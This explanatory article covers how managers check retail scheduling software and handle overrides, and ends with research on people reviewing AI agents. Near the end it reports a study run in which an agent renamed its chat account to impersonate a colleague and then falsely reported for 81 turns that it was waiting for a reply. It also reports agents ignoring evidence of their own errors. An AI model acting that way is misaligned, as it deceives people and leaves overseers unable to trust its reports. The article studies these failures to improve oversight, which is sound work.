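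Managers decide how much to check partly by estimating how often the software is wrong. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examined how well people make such estimates as they gain exposure to an automated aid and as its errors become easier or harder to see.

Both factors matter in a store because a manager can only count the errors she notices. Suppose the software gets 100 of the chain's 8,000 monthly shifts wrong, an error rate of 1.25%. If managers notice 60 errors, the rate looks like 0.75%, and if they notice only 20, it looks like 0.25%. So the worse managers are at spotting errors, the more reliable the software looks to them, and the less reason they see to check it. Using the software for longer won't correct this if they still don't notice the errors.

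People can also trust software too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews studies in which people rejected good advice from accurate systems. It suggests that reviewers do this because they want to feel useful, underestimate how good the systems are even after seeing the statistics, and trust human judgment more. In one of its examples, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer correctly about 60% of the time, and an AI system about 80%. Doctors working with AI made worse diagnoses than the AI would have made alone.

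This is why making managers more suspicious isn't enough. A suspicious manager has a lower threshold for changing a shift, so she catches more errors but also changes more shifts that were fine. If she changes 5% of the 990 sound shifts and makes half of those worse, she introduces about 25 errors in a batch that contained 10. An evaluation of any remedy should count the good decisions that reviewers reject as well as the bad ones they accept. Manzey and colleagues measured only how often students accepted wrong diagnoses, so some of the improvement after a failure may have come from general distrust. But the students also looked at more of the evidence, which should have helped them tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

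### Time, effort and lost skill

According to the 2010 review, complacency arises mainly when other work competes for people's attention. Most store managers have such competing work, and the effect of workload in the air traffic experiment is consistent with the review's finding.

People also skip more of a check when it takes more effort. In the first Berlin experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed only two. When a check also required them to intervene in the system and see what happened, they completed 91% of it. These students were in a laboratory with only two small side tasks, so a manager who has to look up a payroll record in another program while a customer waits would probably skip far more.

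The obvious remedy is to make checking easier. The rota could show, next to each name, the hours since the previous shift and the local legal minimum. Students in the Berlin experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening nearly all the ones they needed, which suggests that people can choose sensibly what to skip when they know which evidence matters. Managers also need protected time. A manager with 20 minutes to check 50 shifts has 24 seconds for each, however thorough she is told to be.

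Skill is harder to protect. A manager who has never written a rota may not know what a good draft looks like. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which people took longer to make decisions after losing an automated planning aid, especially those whose aid had done the most. The Berlin students, by contrast, kept their skill at diagnosing faults, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. Writing one rota a month by hand might keep a manager in practice, but nobody has established how often is enough.

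### Do explanations help?

Another popular remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. A rota might include a note that four cashiers are scheduled for Saturday because sales were high on the last three Saturdays. The manager could then see that the software had not accounted for the street festival.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among set options. People who had AI advice with explanations (explainable AI, or XAI) did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the advice.

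An effect of 0.09 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations does better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

Even this gain may be overstated, since it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). The type of explanation didn't clearly matter, whether it listed the factors behind a recommendation, gave similar past cases, or described what would have changed the result.

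These figures measure overall performance, including cases in which the AI was right. If explanations helped people catch mistakes but also persuaded them to reject some correct advice, the average would not show either effect. So explanations may still help people detect errors, but Haag's result is a good reason not to rely on them as the main safeguard.

### Feedback may matter more

Explanations might work better if people could find out when the explanations were misleading. The evidence comes from a second look at a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 74 studies comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

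Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant did 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the studies included conditions that provided this feedback.

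The researchers then compared results with and without feedback. The numbers in the table are again in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. Given the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies within the credible interval.

| What participants received | Number of results | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
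|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows cover only the studies with explanations, and the gap between them is the most striking result. Without feedback, people who received explanations did clearly worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. This is consistent with the small gain Haag found, because Haag compared people who had explanations with people who had only the advice, an easier standard to beat.

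The evidence for feedback is promising but far from settled. Both positive averages have intervals that include zero, and the average for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results. More importantly, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect held, but they say only experiments can establish the cause.

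Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, and in stores it isn't always. A manager sees the queue the same day if the software schedules too few cashiers, but she sees nothing if it breaks a rest rule. The chain could send each manager a monthly list of the errors that staff or payroll found after she approved the rota. This would cost little and tell her about misses she otherwise never hears of, but its effect on her reviewing is untested.

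### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If errors are too rare to hold a reviewer's attention, the system could show her only the shifts most likely to be wrong. In-Mind proposes systems that handle high-confidence cases automatically and pass the rest to a person. It also suggests labelling confidence as low, medium or high, since people struggle to use percentages. These are proposals rather than tested results.

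Suppose the software sends the manager only the 100 shifts it rates as least certain, and these include 7 of the 10 errors. If she again flags 80% of errors and 5% of sound shifts, she raises about ten flags, more than half of them correct. She reviews a tenth as many shifts and raises far fewer false alarms, but she catches only 5.6 errors on average, compared with 8 when she reviewed everything. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only 7, because the other 3 errors are in shifts the software didn't send.

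Full review would do worse than this example suggests if she got tired or bored, so checking only the doubtful cases might still be the better use of her time. The bigger problem is that confidence scores help identify close calls but often fail to flag the mistakes that repeat in every store. Software that applies the wrong rest rule won't mark the result as doubtful, and a forecast that overlooks Easter may have a high confidence score.

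### Planting errors on purpose

A company could insert a few deliberate errors into draft rotas instead of removing sound shifts from review. It would tell managers that it does this, and remove any errors they miss before staff see the rotas.

The Berlin experiments indirectly support the idea, because people who had experienced a failure later made fewer mistakes of the same kind. Planted errors would also make flags more worth checking. If 10 were added to the 1,000 shifts, the tool would flag 16 errors and about 50 sound shifts, raising the share of flags that lead to an error from 14% to 24%.

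Planted errors would also let the chain measure detection. Normally nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss, because nobody has found those errors. If the chain plants 50 errors and managers catch 30, its best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. The estimate is only useful if the planted errors resemble the real ones, because managers who catch 30 obvious double bookings may still catch none of the illegal rest gaps.

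However, managers may resent planted errors because they feel like a trap, and a planted error that slips through harms a real employee. The experiments also lasted only hours, so we can't tell from them how often a company would need to repeat the exercise.

### Changing the reviewer's job

Most of these remedies are meant to make people better at a job that may be badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

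Most participants in this group began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits. Participants later suggested focusing on a subset, such as tests with full marks, no marks or a narrow fail. One participant, who set out to stop students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the others.

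Participants then designed their own review screens. Some sorted answers by type, and some left out the "accept" button for individual tests so that reviewers would not feel obliged to grade each one. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying into twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, a clear role, feedback, choice of method and a tolerable workload.

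The study did not measure whether these ideas help people find more errors, and twelve graders in a workshop are in a very different position from a manager in her third year of approving rotas. Some of the ideas could backfire. Several participants wanted a friendly, human-like AI to talk to, which Faas and colleagues note might increase bias. Removing the accept button would also remove a record of which shifts the manager had considered.

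Still, it is plausible that bored people who think their work is pointless do it badly, and job design can address problems that a better screen cannot. For example, a manager may spot a bad shift but have no spare staff or wage budget to fix it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A manager who tries a few times to fix bad shifts without the means to do so has little reason to keep looking for them.

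### Check everything or check a sample?

The chain could also have someone at head office thoroughly examine a random sample of shifts. This would mostly be a way to monitor the system over longer periods and decide whether it needs changing, which Gaube and colleagues distinguish from reviewing individual outputs as they appear.

If a share *p* of all shifts is wrong and the auditor examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

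1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shift has a probability p of containing an error, the chance that a sample of n shifts contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, the chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every error she examines, and the other evidence gives good reason to doubt that she will. If she recognises 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 84%, and she needs a sample of nearly 500 to get back to 95%. She would do better to work from the original records and calculate the rest gap herself before she sees whether the software approved it. Otherwise she can accept the same wrong recommendation as the manager.

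The sample also has to be drawn at random from shifts across the whole chain. Suppose one of the 40 stores has all 20 of this week's errors. An auditor who picks 300 of the 2,000 shifts at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If she instead picks six stores at random and checks all 50 shifts in each, she also examines 300 shifts, but her chance is only 6 in 40, or 15%.

Finding one error is a modest goal, however. A sample of 300 of the 2,000 shifts contains, on average, 3 of the 20 errors. Managers who review every shift and catch 80% of the errors would find 16. Reviewing every shift is therefore much better for a worker with a bad shift, provided that managers maintain that rate.

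An audit works best on errors that repeat, such as using the wrong rest rule, because the auditor needs to find only one case to search the records for the others. She also has time to look closely if she checks only 300 of the 2,000 shifts, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Checking all 2,000 in the same time would leave 45 seconds per shift, which may not be enough to look up the local rule. Finding one isolated mistake doesn't help her locate the next, so the chain still depends on managers and the staff who have to work the shifts to catch those.

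A clean audit can also leave many errors undetected. Even if a perfect auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 shifts, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 80 bad shifts a month in a chain that schedules 8,000.

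## What happens when managers can override scheduling software?

A manager who finds a bad shift in a draft rota will usually want to change it, but the number of overrides can be very different from the number of errors managers catch. Employers may be tempted to use one as a measure of the other because software can log every change automatically, which makes overrides much easier to count than errors.

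### Four possible outcomes

The software's shift is either right or wrong, and the manager either changes it or leaves it alone:

| | Manager changes the shift | Manager leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software was wrong | Correct override | Missed error |
| Software was right | Mistaken override | Correct acceptance |

An override count adds up the left-hand column, while the detection rate depends on the top row.

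Suppose 10 of 1,000 shifts are wrong. One manager changes 50 shifts, including 8 of the wrong ones. Another changes 50 shifts, including only 2 of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first corrects 80% of the errors and the second corrects 20%. A third manager changes only 8 shifts, all of them wrong, and is the best reviewer of the three despite having the lowest override rate, 0.8%.

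In general,

override rate = pD + (1 − p)F

where *p* is the share of shifts that are wrong, *D* is the share of wrong shifts that the manager changes, and *F* is the share of sound shifts that she changes. If 1% of shifts are wrong, going from catching no errors to catching all of them raises the override rate by only one percentage point. Changing 6% of the sound shifts instead of 2% raises it by about four points. So when errors are rare, the override rate mostly shows how willing managers are to change shifts that were fine.

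To estimate the share of errors that managers catch, an auditor also has to check the shifts they left alone. Suppose managers override 400 of the chain's 8,000 monthly shifts, and the auditor decides that 64 of those were wrong before the override. She then checks 500 of the other 7,600 and finds 2 errors. That suggests managers missed about 30 errors and caught 68%. But with only 2 errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 95%.

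The table also simplifies what managers do. A manager may change a shift because someone called in sick after the software drafted the rota, so a change doesn't always mean the draft was wrong. She may also notice an error but leave it because nobody else can work, or replace one bad shift with another.

### What is known about overrides in shops?

The closest research to the retail example is Kwon's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024). Its first chapter, written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The three researchers had already written about the subject in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022).

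This work is a reason not to count every override as a failure to follow good advice. However, it addresses how overriding can help, not whether a typical override does. Labour productivity is what a store produces or sells per hour of work. It doesn't measure errors, and it can rise when staff or customers are worse off.

Suppose a store sells $10,000 of goods with 400 hours of work, or $25 per hour. The manager overrides the rota to cut 20 hours, and sales fall to $9,800. Productivity rises by about 3%, to $25.79 per hour. Whether the override was a good decision depends on the profit margin and the cost of an hour of work, though the people who lost 20 hours of pay may well consider it a mistake either way.

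The dissertation's other chapters deal with some of these trade-offs. In one, Kwon and Raman study how inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. They argue that such schedules may help managers match staffing to demand but may harm employees' well-being and performance. So if a manager moves a cashier's shift to suit this week's forecast, the cashier may be late more often afterward, and the store might blame the cashier. Another chapter evaluates the effects of Fair Workweek laws and discusses flexible scheduling as a possible key driver of productivity. The same schedule changes may therefore benefit a store and be unpleasant for its staff.

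### When the software has the wrong facts

Managers sometimes override software because its information is out of date. A 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman, *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, examines this problem using evidence from algorithmic labour scheduling. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles, cites the paper.

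Inaccurate inputs make override counts even harder to interpret. If nobody updates the record of the employee with Tuesday evening classes, the software may give her a Tuesday shift every week and her manager may move it every week. The log will then show 52 correct overrides in a year, all caused by one wrong entry. Correcting that entry would eliminate these overrides, although neither the software nor the manager would have improved.

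The override also depends on the manager knowing about the classes. If she leaves and her replacement relies on the same record, overrides will fall because fewer errors are noticed. An employer that sees fewer overrides therefore needs to find out whether its data have improved or its managers know less.

Correcting the software's inputs is probably one of the most efficient ways to reduce errors, because one correction prevents many. Managers still need overrides, since some facts change too late to enter and the software has no field for others. For example, a store's software may record when employees are available but not that two new employees shouldn't run the returns desk together.

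### Why did overrides help at one retailer and hurt at another?

Belk, an American department-store chain, is a popular example of successful overriding. *Optimizing work schedules* (UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, 2015) reports that Belk let people override its automated scheduling, which they did about half the time, and that gross profit rose by 2% within a few months.

This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the overrides caused the increase. The account describes no comparison group, and a department store's profits can change over a few months because of the season, prices or a new product range. Belk may also have made other changes when it gave people more say over schedules.

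Overrides can also raise gross profit while leaving a store worse off, because gross profit is sales minus the cost of the goods sold and usually excludes store wages. Suppose a store earns $1 million in gross profit and overrides raise this by 2%, or $20,000. The store is $5,000 better off if managers added 1,000 hours at $15 each to achieve this, but $2,500 worse off if they added 1,500 hours.

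Belk's 50% override rate also doesn't mean that half of its schedules were wrong. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, software that schedules in 15-minute intervals, however sophisticated, usually gets at least half of those intervals wrong. By that standard, almost every schedule might contain something to correct, but many of the errors would be trivial, such as having one more cashier than necessary from 2.15 to 2.30.

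Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) provides stronger causal evidence. They tested how letting managers at a car parts retailer override a data-driven decision tool affected profits. On average, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

The retailer's merchants did better than the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle, but worse on mature and declining products.

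One plausible explanation is that the tool had less relevant history for growing products. When a car model is new, past sales may be a poor guide to how many replacement parts its owners will need, and a merchant may have learned something useful from customers or suppliers. For an old part with years of steady sales, a merchant's hunch probably adds less. Kesavan and Kushwaha note that firms allow overrides partly because managers might have information the tool lacks. Their results suggest this information is much more useful in some cases than in others.

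So a negative average is not enough reason to ban all overrides. Suppose managers make 100 overrides. The 25 on growing products gain $40 each, and the 75 on mature and declining products lose $20 each, for a total loss of $500. Banning all overrides would avoid that loss, but banning only those on mature and declining products would leave the retailer with a gain of $1,000.

In scheduling, a new store, a street festival or the first week after a competitor closes might be like a growing product. An ordinary Tuesday in a store with ten years of records is more like a mature one. This comparison is a guess, because choosing car parts is very different from setting people's working hours. A retailer could test it by comparing overrides in new and established stores.

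The two cases don't directly contradict each other. Belk's figure comes from scheduling but provides little evidence about causation. The car-parts experiment provides better evidence about causation, but for a different kind of decision. Neither shows whether overriding a work schedule is a good idea on average.

### Why profit is a poor measure here

Both retailers judged overrides by profit, which is a sensible measure when the error is having too few staff or the wrong stock, but much less so when the error harms a worker.

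Suppose the manager notices that the cashier's rest between shifts is illegally short and gives her morning shift to someone else, who costs $40 more. Sales stay the same, so this correct override looks like a $40 mistake in the profit figures unless the analysis includes the penalty the store might have paid for breaking the law.

Errors like this can last a long time when a company measures only sales and labour costs. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School describes Starbucks baristas who had to close a store and reopen it within five hours. A system that only compares staffing with demand might give that schedule a good score.

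A manager can also use an override to make a worker's schedule worse. She might cancel a shift at short notice because the shop is quiet, or give the best hours to her friends. So letting managers override the software does not necessarily protect workers from it. To find out whether overrides help workers, an employer would have to compare things like rest violations, late changes and shifts outside workers' availability before and after each override, along with profit.

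### Amazon and the managers who wanted the software off

Amazon, by contrast, has reportedly considered limiting managers' ability to override software that moves warehouse workers between tasks. Business Insider reported on internal documents about the software in June and July 2026. The documents show what some people at Amazon planned and complained about at the time, but they are not an independent evaluation of the software.

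One of the systems, Full Facility Load Balancing, uses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data to work out where a warehouse needs staff, then recommends moving people. According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report, the system updates its calculations about every three minutes. That would be about 200 updates over a ten-hour shift, which would leave a manager who checked each one little time for anything else.

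Amazon's documents projected savings of $193 million and nearly 7 million labour hours a year. That is about $28 for each hour saved, so most of the projected savings appear to come from paying for fewer hours. Amazon has said such projections are theoretical because the system is still being tested.

The July report said that some managers responded by overriding the recommendations and others by asking engineers to turn the automation off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, describes an exchange soon after Amazon first tested enforcement. A warehouse manager asked for the system to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, an Amazon product manager replied that the team would temporarily disable enforcement.

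The managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after brief dips in package volume, moved people away from urgent work, and prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. One said the software's changes caused packages to circulate repeatedly through the building instead of being processed the first time. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* also reports that some workers had no tasks while different systems synchronised.

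These are plausible examples of knowledge the software lacked. A manager on the floor may know that a truck is about to arrive, so a three-minute lull is a bad reason to send people elsewhere. However, not everything managers believe is useful local knowledge. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy male worker was much better at "chasing" than a small woman of 67. The manager may have watched both of them work, or may have assumed that an older woman would be worse. An override based on that assumption could be unfair to both workers.

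Some managers also wanted to keep more people than the software recommended so that their own areas would stay productive. This can hurt the warehouse as a whole, even when it is sensible for the manager. If each of ten areas keeps two spare workers, 20 people are unavailable to help at a station where packages are piling up.

According to the internal documents, some sites had too many staff, exploited loopholes, or manually changed time records to hide hours. Such workarounds make overrides hard to count because they don't necessarily appear in the log. If the software learns from those time records, the hidden hours may make its later recommendations worse.

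Amazon concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". IT之家 adds that Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations, and that one measure of success was a reduction in manual staffing changes.

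Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. Its spokesperson said the company was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software was meant to give them better information. The spokesperson also said that the quotations came from an early planning document, that the Slack channel represented only a handful of managers, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Amazon said it would keep improving the system using test results and employee feedback.

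Both accounts could be partly true, since managers may have the final say now while the company plans to reduce their discretion later. Complaints in the pilot's feedback channel also don't measure how often the software is wrong, because managers had less reason to write there when it worked.

### What would enforcement remove?

Enforcing the software's schedules would prevent both mistaken overrides and correct ones. Whether this reduces harm depends on how many there are of each and how serious their consequences are.

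Suppose the software recommends 1,000 staff moves, of which 30 are wrong. Managers block 20 of the wrong moves but also 80 that would have helped. The result is 90 mistakes (10 bad moves and 80 missed opportunities), compared with 30 if managers had to accept every recommendation.

If all mistakes are equally bad, enforcement looks much better on these numbers. But if a bad move does five times as much harm as blocking a good one, the total harm is 10 × 5 + 80 = 130 with overrides and 30 × 5 = 150 with enforcement, so it's better to let managers override. The two options break even when a bad move does four times as much harm, because managers block four good moves for every bad one they prevent.

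This suggests that managers' freedom to override the software should depend on the decision. A warehouse could enforce a recommendation to move someone between two similar packing stations but always let a supervisor stop a move that would leave a dangerous task understaffed. A retailer could be strict about small changes to predicted customer numbers but let managers act immediately on illness, legal limits and safety.

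Amazon's documents also included a scientific argument for enforcement, that the company could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. This argument has some merit. If managers change a staffing plan and the warehouse has a good day, we don't know whether the original plan would have worked even better or led to a disaster.

But enforcing every recommendation has the opposite problem, since nobody then sees what the managers' plans would have achieved. A better test would randomly assign some shifts or warehouses to follow the recommendations and let managers override them at others, then compare safety, delays, workload and cost. It would need exceptions for obvious danger and legal violations. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment shows that firms can test managers' discretion. Its results differed by product stage, so the test should also compare different kinds of decision.

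The number of overrides would be a particularly bad measure of success for such a test, because strict enforcement reduces it even if the software's recommendations are bad. A fall in overrides is more informative when managers remain free to make them and have no reason to hide them.

Amazon had earlier tried something similar with AutoFlow, a staffing program whose early recommendations included putting half an employee at one station and half at another, according to BloombergQuint. In spring 2019, executives told managers at a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on the program's recommendations, which it updated every 15 minutes. Managers could override the program if they saw something go wrong, but mostly had to hold back. A manager who ran the shipping department there recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall", so that the software's makers could learn from it. He believed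 his team would have done better than the software at the time.

Letting software fail may help its developers find problems, but the people in the warehouse have to deal with each failure. A company could learn some of the same things by recording the software's recommendation without acting on it and asking managers why they disagreed. This wouldn't show the full consequences of following the recommendation, but it would catch errors such as assigning half an employee to a station, and the warehouse wouldn't have to run on a faulty schedule to reveal them.

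### Do people overreact when they see software fail?

Managers sometimes object to software without having better information. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a person. In their experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

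This is the opposite of automation bias, but a manager can show both. She may stop trusting the software's forecasts because she remembers the queue on a Saturday it predicted would be quiet, yet keep accepting schedules with illegally short breaks between shifts because she has never noticed them. Whether people trust software too much or too little therefore depends partly on which errors they can see.

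*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) examined people who plan stock and supplies. It combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to one based on AI.

How much people changed the forecasts depended mainly on the algorithm's performance. They lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. But they responded more strongly to errors from a system described as AI than to similar errors from a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it performs poorly.

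These planners adjusted forecasts in a sensible direction and noticed improvement rather than rejecting algorithms altogether, which is better than the simplest account of algorithm aversion would suggest. The experiments also matter because a real switch to AI changes both the label and the forecasting model, which makes it harder to tell from field data alone which one people are responding to.

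Larger adjustments can be correct if the forecast has a consistent bias, but they make it less accurate when a manager mistakes random error for bias. Suppose a forecast of Saturday customers is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 40. If it was 40 too high last week and the manager cuts this week's forecast by 40, the adjusted forecast contains last week's random error as well as this week's. If she does this every week, the standard deviation of the error rises from 40 to about 57.

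The trade-off is easy to calculate if the errors are independent from week to week. Let *b* be the forecast's consistent bias and σ the standard deviation of its random error. The average squared error is

- b² + σ² if the manager leaves the forecast alone
- 2σ² if she corrects it by last week's error
- σ²(1 + 1/n) if she corrects it by the average error over the last *n* weeks.

Adjusting the forecast by last week's error helps only if the bias is larger than σ, which is 40 customers here. Adjusting by the average error over ten weeks helps once the bias exceeds about 13 customers. So a manager should usually wait for several errors in the same direction before correcting for bias. She doesn't need to wait if she knows something specific about next Saturday, such as a road closure.

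McKinley and colleagues similarly suggest that planners intervene when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems. This advice is good for forecasts but too narrow for staff schedules, because a manager should also intervene when an accurate forecast leads to an unsafe or illegal shift.

### Learning from overrides

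Overrides can help an employer find faults in the software, but only if the employer records more than the fact that they happened. A useful record would include the original recommendation, the manager's change, the reason for it and what happened afterwards.

The reason a manager gives for an override determines who should act. If she writes "Tuesday classes", somebody in the store should update the employee's availability. If she writes "festival", the forecasting team may need to add local events. If several managers in one city write "not enough rest", head office should check the software's rest rule straight away. Without these reasons, all three cases would look like managers moving shifts around.

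Patterns in overrides across stores can reveal errors that one manager might treat as a local problem. If 30 of the chain's 40 managers add a cashier on Easter Saturday, a forecasting error is a more likely explanation than 30 managers each being overcautious. The forecast may still be wrong without such a pattern, because managers may have missed the same problem or given up trying to correct it.

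Training the software simply to copy what managers do would be risky because it would learn their mistakes as well as their knowledge, including any habit of keeping spare staff or giving unpopular shifts to the same people. An employer should first check which overrides improved the outcome, using measures that include the effects on staff.

Researchers are working on better ways to combine human judgment with software. John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, recommends measuring the biases of both AI systems and their users, then correcting for them automatically. In earlier work, he, Brau and Enno Siemsen tested Human-Guided Learning, a technique for integrating planners' judgment with forecasting models, according to Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school. These approaches should be more useful than accepting every override or ignoring them all, although forecasting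 methods can't settle disagreements about what counts as a fair schedule.

Workers also have relevant knowledge. A cashier knows when her last bus leaves, and a technician knows which repair always takes longer than the system allows. If they can only raise these problems after the software has produced a schedule, the manager has to fix each one by hand.

Janine Berg and Hannah Johnston describe an alternative in a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), which examines the objectives, data and programming of personnel software. In one of their examples, recounted in People Matters' *AI in HR needs human judgement, not just blind automation*, a telecommunications company designed its scheduling system with field technicians. Productivity rose by 10%, and absences related to mental health fell significantly.

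This case is especially useful because absence reflects the effect on workers more directly than anything in the Belk or car-parts results. But it is only one company, and a better schedule, better software or the experience of being consulted could each explain part of the improvement. The technicians' involvement may also have led to the software being given a different objective, such as fewer long drives, which later overrides would not have changed.

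Berg and Johnston acknowledge that involving workers may slow a system's introduction. The retail chain might need to hold several meetings with workers before launch to discuss rest, travel and childcare. It would still need overrides for when an employee calls in sick on Saturday morning, but her manager might no longer have to use them every week to correct the same bad shift.

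## How well do people check AI agents that do whole tasks?

The scheduling software described so far shows the manager a shift that she can change. An *AI agent* may show her much less. It is a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that uses tools to carry out a task with several steps, with little or no approval between them. A store's agent might read the leave requests, draft the rota, message staff and update payroll, then report that it has finished. The manager can check the finished work and read a long record of how the agent did it.

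Experiments from 2026 suggest that people often miss errors in the work of AI agents. Most of this evidence concerns computer code and answers to questions. We can learn a lot from it about how checking goes wrong, but we shouldn't use its detection rates to predict how many bad shifts a manager would catch.

### How one wrong assumption spreads

Suppose the cashier takes a week's holiday and writes, "I'm away until Friday." She means that Friday is her last day off, but the agent assumes she can work that day.

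| Step | What the agent does | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reads leave requests | Notes that she is available from Friday | Comparing the note with her message |
| Drafts the rota | Gives her Friday's closing shift | The manager remembering her holiday |
| Messages staff | Sends her the shift and tells the colleague who had offered to cover that he isn't needed | Her reply, if she reads work messages on holiday |
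| Updates payroll | Records four days of paid leave instead of five | Comparing the payroll entry with her message |

The mistake is easy to see only at the first step, where the agent's note appears next to her message. After that, the agent works from its own note. The rota has no gaps and breaks no rules. Comparing it with payroll would normally be a reassuring check, but here the two match because both come from the same note.

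If the cashier replies that she will still be in Spain on Friday, the agent may treat this as a request to swap the shift. It then finds cover, which corrects the rota, but she still loses a day of holiday pay.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Say the weekly job has 90 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this kind of calculation is only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make others more likely. But it shows why a manager can't skip the checking just because each step is reliable. Reading all 90 steps at 20 seconds each would take her half an hour, so she might prefer to write the rota herself.

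### Do agents notice their own mistakes?

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Most runs involved answering research questions, and a few involved programming. In the question-answering runs, the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. Even when something flagged a problem, agents usually tried a different next action but kept the mistaken belief. The store's agent does this when it finds cover for Friday but leaves payroll unchanged.

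These figures cover only failed runs. They leave out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed, so agents probably use contrary evidence more often than the figures suggest. An AI model classified the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not have people check how well it agreed with human judgment. They did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. The labels marked the decisive mistake, which is slightly different from the first mistake that the model marked. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs.

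Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, which is closer to office work. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who saw only the latest update would have thought Alex was slow to answer.

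### What do people miss when the work looks finished?

The most detailed evidence on human checking comes from an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people who could write at least basic Python six short programming tasks each and a coding agent. The tasks were parts of a system for running classes, such as building attendance lists and working out what members owed.

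The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, it had a *silent defect*, which those tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

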